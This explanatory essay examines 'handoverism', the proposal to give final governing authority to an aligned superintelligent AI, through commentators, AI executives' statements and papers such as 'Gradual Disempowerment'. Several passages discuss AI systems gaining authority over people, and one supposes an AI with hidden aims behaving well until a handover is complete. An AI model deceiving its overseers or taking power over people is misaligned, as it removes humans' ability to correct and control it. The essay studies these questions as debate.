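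On Teslo's (2026) reading in *Handing over humanity*, Alexander seems to favour the last arrangement. If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would prompt it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". This has some logic, because any narrower instruction would be a human guess about what is good, and if the AI knew better, the guess could only hinder it.

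Teslo considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete account of a handover. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the plan so implausible that he didn't know where to start, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. He blamed an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people, like him, who don't. The value of a handover depends on who is right. If a superintelligent government would be only slightly better than a competent human one, then even a small w in the formula V = R + wP is enough to justify keeping humans in government. Alexander's proposal is tempting only if the gap in results is enormous.

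### Consent, conflict and the lack of an alternative

Teslo published her reply on 11 November, three weeks after she moved to San Francisco. She found more resignation than enthusiasm. Someone building AI at a large lab told her that a handover was not his preferred outcome, but he could see no other option once superintelligence existed, and it was much better than everyone dying. Parekh reports her estimate, based on conversations rather than a survey, that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the labs holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside the labs.

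She objects that it is unclear how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent. This objection is instrumental because it would no longer apply if somebody found a way. She also asks where the consent of most of humanity comes in, which is a claim on behalf of the people affected. Better results don't satisfy that claim, but the people affected could waive it in a referendum. Judging by the Blue Rose poll, they probably would not do so at present. Alexander's condition that "we" be satisfied with the AI also doesn't specify who "we" are.

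Consent to a handover is also harder to give than consent to a machine judge. A defendant can choose a machine judge without affecting anyone else's trial, but an AI with final authority over government would also govern the people who voted against it. Elections bind the losing side too, but only until the next election, whereas a permanent handover would also bind people born too late to vote on it.

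Teslo's remaining complaints come closest to claiming that participation has intrinsic value. She sees no satisfying account of how people would stay useful to one another, and she dislikes the idea of humans becoming the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction others decide. Both complaints would apply even if the AI were perfectly kind. An instrumentalist would ask whether Teslo objects to the lost role itself or expects people to be unhappy without it.

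In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, posted on 25 November, the writer Jack Despain Zhou (2026) argues that every person and every group is a coalition of wills struggling for control, and so has no single will for an AI to carry out. He rejects the idea that anyone has a "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and had thought further.

A group can lack a single will. Suppose a third of citizens rank parks first, roads second and schools third, another third rank roads first, schools second and parks third, and the rest rank schools first, parks second and roads third. Two thirds then prefer parks to roads, two thirds prefer roads to schools, and two thirds prefer schools to parks. Whichever the AI builds, two thirds of citizens would have preferred a particular alternative.

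Parliaments face the same problem and still govern, so the problem doesn't show that an AI would govern worse. Zhou's more distinctive point is that a permanent peace between conflicting wills means permanent losers, who are right to reject their disempowerment. In a parliament, the people who wanted schools and lost can try again next year. An AI could give each group its turn, so that no group would lose every time. Anyone satisfied by that was objecting to the results rather than to the loss of power. It probably would not satisfy Zhou, who thinks the only future worth building is one that lets people perfect themselves, rather than one that solves all their problems for them.

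In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz opposes handover too, but doubts that its opponents have anything better to offer. He knows of only one plan that avoids handover and is not at least as doomed: "to not build superintelligent AIs in the first place". He thinks the other proposals either involve something worse or would soon fail. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, for example, suggests that people could stay in control by monitoring AIs and keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz replies that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

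This is mostly an argument about results, as a rough calculation shows. Teslo reports that many people in San Francisco put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or higher. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 10% chance means 820 million expected deaths. About 62 million people die each year from all causes, so even if superintelligence would end death the day it arrived, a delay of up to 13 years would save more of the people now alive than would die during it, provided that the delay removed the whole risk. If the risk is 1%, the limit is little more than one year. The calculation gives no weight to participation, so an instrumentalist and her opponents could agree to wait.

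### What the AI companies said

On 25 November, the news site Axios reported that rival executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. The report, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), relied largely on unnamed sources. It quoted Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, as writing that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, called handover an extremely common view in AI safety circles, but added that not everyone who expects it thinks it is good.

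Mills also cited an Anthropic slide from several years ago that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei rejected the report the same day, calling it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that people should "never sacrifice" legitimacy or self-determination to gain efficiency or security. In *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei wrote that handing governance to AI is "a terrible idea", but that he considers this separate from letting AI complete a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Amodei thinks more autonomy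 for AI is clearly desirable in many such tasks and would save a lot of lives.

*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared handover to autocracy and argued that faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination, even if a central authority could make them. He thus concedes better results, at least in speed, but still rejects handover. Taken literally, "never" also rules out any finite w, because it forbids trading self-determination for efficiency or security, however large the gain. Few people would hold to that if the alternative was a plague that killed half the population, and democracies already suspend some ordinary procedures in emergencies. "Never" is more plausible as a rule against giving up self-government permanently.

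According to Mills, Amodei had earlier said that people will often want to "stay in charge" even where an AI would decide better. If he meant that staying in charge is worth some loss for its own sake, he holds the intrinsic view, at least in those cases. But he may have meant that people should accept worse decisions now to avoid losing control later, which an instrumentalist could also say.

His line between governing and completing tasks is not always clear. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps following principles derived from human values. He did not present this as a plan, but deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do.

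Critics doubted the denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his previous remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and finds other Anthropic leaders much more explicit. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such a technology at all. Lovely also quotes a February interview in which Amodei suggested that representative governments might have input into the document that sets out Claude's values, but said he wouldn't do this today because legislation is so slow. This reasoning puts speed ahead of democratic input, though on a much smaller question than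 who governs.

Mowshowitz, however, found the denial consistent with every public statement of Amodei's that he knew of, and doubted that the slide had gone through full corporate approval. Amodei's rival Altman had used the same words earlier that month, calling a gradual handover a "terrible idea." Amodei accused other executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans. All these companies have commercial reasons to reassure a public that dislikes the idea of a handover, so their statements are weak evidence of what their leaders would do with an aligned superintelligence.

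### Why an instrumentalist might keep control

A person who cares only about results still has good reasons to refuse a handover. One is that she cannot be sure the AI is aligned. If it made no serious mistakes in 3,000 independent test decisions, testers could be 95% confident only that its rate of serious mistakes was below about one in 1,000. An AI that made a million decisions a year for a government could still make hundreds of serious mistakes, and some could be disastrous.

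More tests would lower that figure, but only if they resembled the real job. Nobody can safely test an AI by giving it final authority over a society, because nobody could take that authority back if the test went badly. An AI with aims of its own would also have a strong reason to behave well until the handover was complete. Researchers can examine a system's internal workings for signs of hidden aims, but their methods are still imperfect.

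Irreversibility makes this uncertainty much more expensive. Suppose that human government is worth 80 points a year, a good AI government 100 and a bad one nothing. If people can dismiss a bad AI after a year and return to governing themselves, the totals over ten years are:

| Choice | If the AI is good | If the AI is bad | Chance of a good AI needed to beat human government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human government | 800 | 800 | – |
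| Permanent handover | 1,000 | 0 | 80% |
| Handover people can cancel | 1,000 | 720 | 29% |

The figures are invented, but in general, the harder a mistake is to undo, the surer people should be before they risk it. Under the option that does best here, people can dismiss the AI, so it does not have final authority. This is closer to hiring an AI government on a contract than to a full handover.

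Alexander's side could reply that people might also dismiss a good AI by mistake. If there is a 25% chance that they dismiss a good AI at the end of the first year, the cancellable arrangement is worth 955 points when the AI is good. A permanent handover is then better only if the chance of a good AI is above about 94%. A careful instrumentalist should therefore want much stronger evidence before giving up the power to cancel than before letting an AI govern on trial.

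"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control even if nobody proposed a handover and no AI rebelled. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. They serve people partly because they depend on them.
2. This dependence gives people power beyond their votes. They can strike, emigrate or refuse to fight.
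3. AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people. A company or government that uses it gains an advantage over one that doesn't, so most of them do.
4. As institutions come to need people less, they lose a reason to look after them.
5. The losses reinforce one another. Companies that earn their money through AI can press for laws that suit them, for instance, while AI systems increasingly shape the culture in which people decide what to object to.
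6. Eventually people no longer have enough influence to reverse the change.

Governments depend on their workers for tax revenue. In 2024 individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied more than four fifths of US federal revenue, so a government that ruined its workers would lose much of its income. If a few AI companies paid most of the tax, the government would have more to fear from offending them. Some oil-rich states already get most of their money without taxing their people much, and several give their citizens generous benefits but little say in government. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy long before it found oil.

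In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, an OpenAI employee who writes as roon described something similar from the inside, writing that organisations, whatever their original goal, converge on bringing AI about faster and giving more of themselves to it. If that is right, executives will not prevent a handover just by rejecting it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, warns that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan" and that very strong forces will push towards handover.

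All of this counts against trusting institutions that no longer need people, and a deliberate handover would end that need all at once. But supporters of a handover can use the same argument. If competition is going to make people unnecessary anyway, their interests will be safe only if whatever holds power cares about them without needing them, as an aligned AI would by definition. People might then do better to choose their ruler while they still have the leverage to insist on a good one. Whether that is wise depends again on how well they can tell a good ruler from a bad one.

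### If the AI really were perfect

Suppose everyone knows that the AI is aligned and will stay aligned. Suppose also that no rival could displace it, and that people would be as healthy, skilled and content under it as they would be governing themselves. Nobody could then expect to gain by taking government back, so the irreversibility of the handover would not affect the results. Any remaining objection would have to be about something other than results.

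The handoverist now has a dilemma for anyone who wants people to go on deciding. If people choose what the AI would have chosen, their choice changes nothing, and if they choose something else, the result will usually be worse, because the AI picks the best option it can find.

The word "usually" matters because some questions have no best answer. If, as Tasioulas argued, several sentences for a robbery are equally defensible, people can pick one without making things worse. The same may be true of larger questions, such as whether a society should be quiet and rural or crowded and inventive. The AI could rule out the bad options and leave people to choose among the rest.

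Other options are good partly because of who chose them. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon wrote in "The Significance of Choice" (1988) that he wanted to pick the pictures for his own walls and write his own lectures, even though an art expert or a talented graduate student might do it better. The expert's pictures wouldn't show Scanlon's taste. A constitution may be a little like that. A people could prefer a slightly clumsy one they wrote themselves to a flawless one from a machine, because theirs records what they decided they owed one another.

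The claim that a choice changes nothing if it matches the AI's also confuses two comparisons. Suppose a town votes for the bridge that the AI would have built. The result is the same as if the AI had decided. But if the town had voted for the other bridge, the builders would have built that one. The townspeople participated fully because the result depended on their vote.

But a town that chooses its own bridge may choose the wrong one. The expected loss from keeping a decision is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do. If an unaided town chooses badly 20% of the time and a bad choice loses 10 points, the expected loss is 2 points. If the AI explains the options first and mistakes fall to 2%, the expected loss is 0.2 points, and a very modest w is enough to justify the vote. So with a perfect adviser, people could in many cases keep deciding and lose little. They would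 have to understand the advice well enough to refuse it. Otherwise they would only be signing a machine's decisions, as a careless welfare referee does.

This works badly for decisions in which one mistake is catastrophic. A 0.1% chance of starting a war that kills 100 million people means 100,000 expected deaths, and hardly anyone thinks participation is worth that. A Kemalist AI or a night watchman could be limited to blocking choices of that kind. People would then decide most questions for themselves, but not the most serious ones, which are probably the decisions Teslo and Zhou most want them to keep. A teenager whose parents let her decide everything except whether to drive drunk still has plenty of agency, but unlike these citizens, she will eventually be free of that control.

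### Choices that a machine carries out

Vladimir Nesov's *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* disputes the assumption that a superintelligence would make human choices unnecessary. It extends an old argument about free will. A person acts through physical processes, and someone who knew the laws of physics and every detail of her brain could perhaps predict everything she does. Many philosophers think she still makes her own decisions, since what happens depends on what she decides. Nesov argues that this would also be true if a superintelligence knew what she would choose and carried out her choice.

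A superintelligence could also change what she chooses, by manipulating her or rewriting her brain. Nesov therefore proposes looking at all the lives she might have led and discarding those with such interference. Her decisions in the remaining lives, taken together, count as her legitimate decision. A superintelligence cannot make that decision for her, because too much help would make the result its decision rather than hers. In that sense, he argues, she remains necessary for finding out what she would decide.

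Alexander does show that having a powerful servant is compatible with agency. A minister whose officials carry out her orders perfectly has not lost control of her department, even if they can guess the orders in advance. But his fifth arrangement gives the AI the power to choose, rather than having it carry out people's choices. Physics is also an imperfect comparison, since it has no aims that might conflict with anyone's.

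Nesov's method of finding a legitimate decision gives the person herself little to do. Suppose an AI works out 1,000 lives that a woman named Ana might have led, finds that she approves a new dam in 550 of them and rejects it in 450, and builds the dam without asking her. Ana's character helped settle the matter, but she never thought about dams and doesn't know that anyone wanted one. She had influence without exercising agency, and most people would say she did not take part.

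The answer also depends on which lives count. If the AI discards 200 of the 550 because a clever campaigner persuaded Ana in them, the vote becomes 350 to 450 and the dam is rejected. Nesov wants to settle such questions mostly by what people decide within the imagined lives. But if the AI chooses which lives to consult first, it has a good deal of power over what Ana supposedly wants. Nesov could insist that the imagined Anas really think the matter through, so that people still do the work, but the Ana who has to live beside the dam may not feel that their work was hers.

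A commenter raised a more ordinary worry, that people would defer to the AI instead of developing and keeping their own skills, including control of their short-term urges. Nesov answered that he was addressing a different claim, that humans become unnecessary for deciding what they want. Both could be right, since Ana's judgement might remain the only source of her decisions while slowly getting worse.

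In "Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency" (2023), Catalin Mitelut, Ben Smith and Peter Vamplew argue that this could happen even if AI always did what people intended. An assistant that acts on someone's intentions also affects what that person intends next. Suppose that each year a man hands his assistant the most tiresome tenth of the decisions he still makes. The assistant never goes against his wishes, but he has fewer of them as he hands over more decisions. After ten years he makes about 35% of his original decisions, and after twenty about 12%.

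Mitelut and colleagues therefore want designers to protect people's long-term agency as a separate aim, rather than assume that satisfying people's intentions will protect it. They also think AI systems, rather than humans, will increasingly have to judge what preserves agency. This has an awkward consequence, since an assistant told to handle a man's finances might decide that he should do them himself.

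Their main concern is safety, which is about results. If the AI is perfect, and the man is safe and content and would make the same requests again, then on the simplest preference theory he has lost nothing. Someone who thinks agency is good in itself will say that he has lost something and is no longer well placed to notice.

That view does not require rejecting a handover. If agency is part of what makes people's lives go well, an AI aligned with their interests would preserve it, even when giving it up would produce a slightly better result. Zhou half hopes for this when he writes that the machine might remember people's words and "hand the pen right back". Anyone who thinks w is large should expect an aligned AI to think so too, and to leave people most of their work and decisions.

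However, the AI would have to keep final authority, since giving it back would end the handover. People would then decide only what the AI allowed them to decide, which Pettit would call domination however kind the AI was. The formula may understate this loss because it gives every bit of participation the same value, so the loss might look tiny if people were still doing nearly everything they do now. If participation is instead worth ten times the square root of P, falling from 1% to zero lowers its value by 1 point, as much as falling from 100% to 81%.

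The argument so far does not prove that the value of participation takes this form. An instrumentalist would ask what people under a perfect AI would notice was missing, and on most days they might notice nothing. But a tenant whose perfect landlord never raises the rent and would never evict her still does not own her house, and some people would pay a little to own it even if they never meant to change anything about it.
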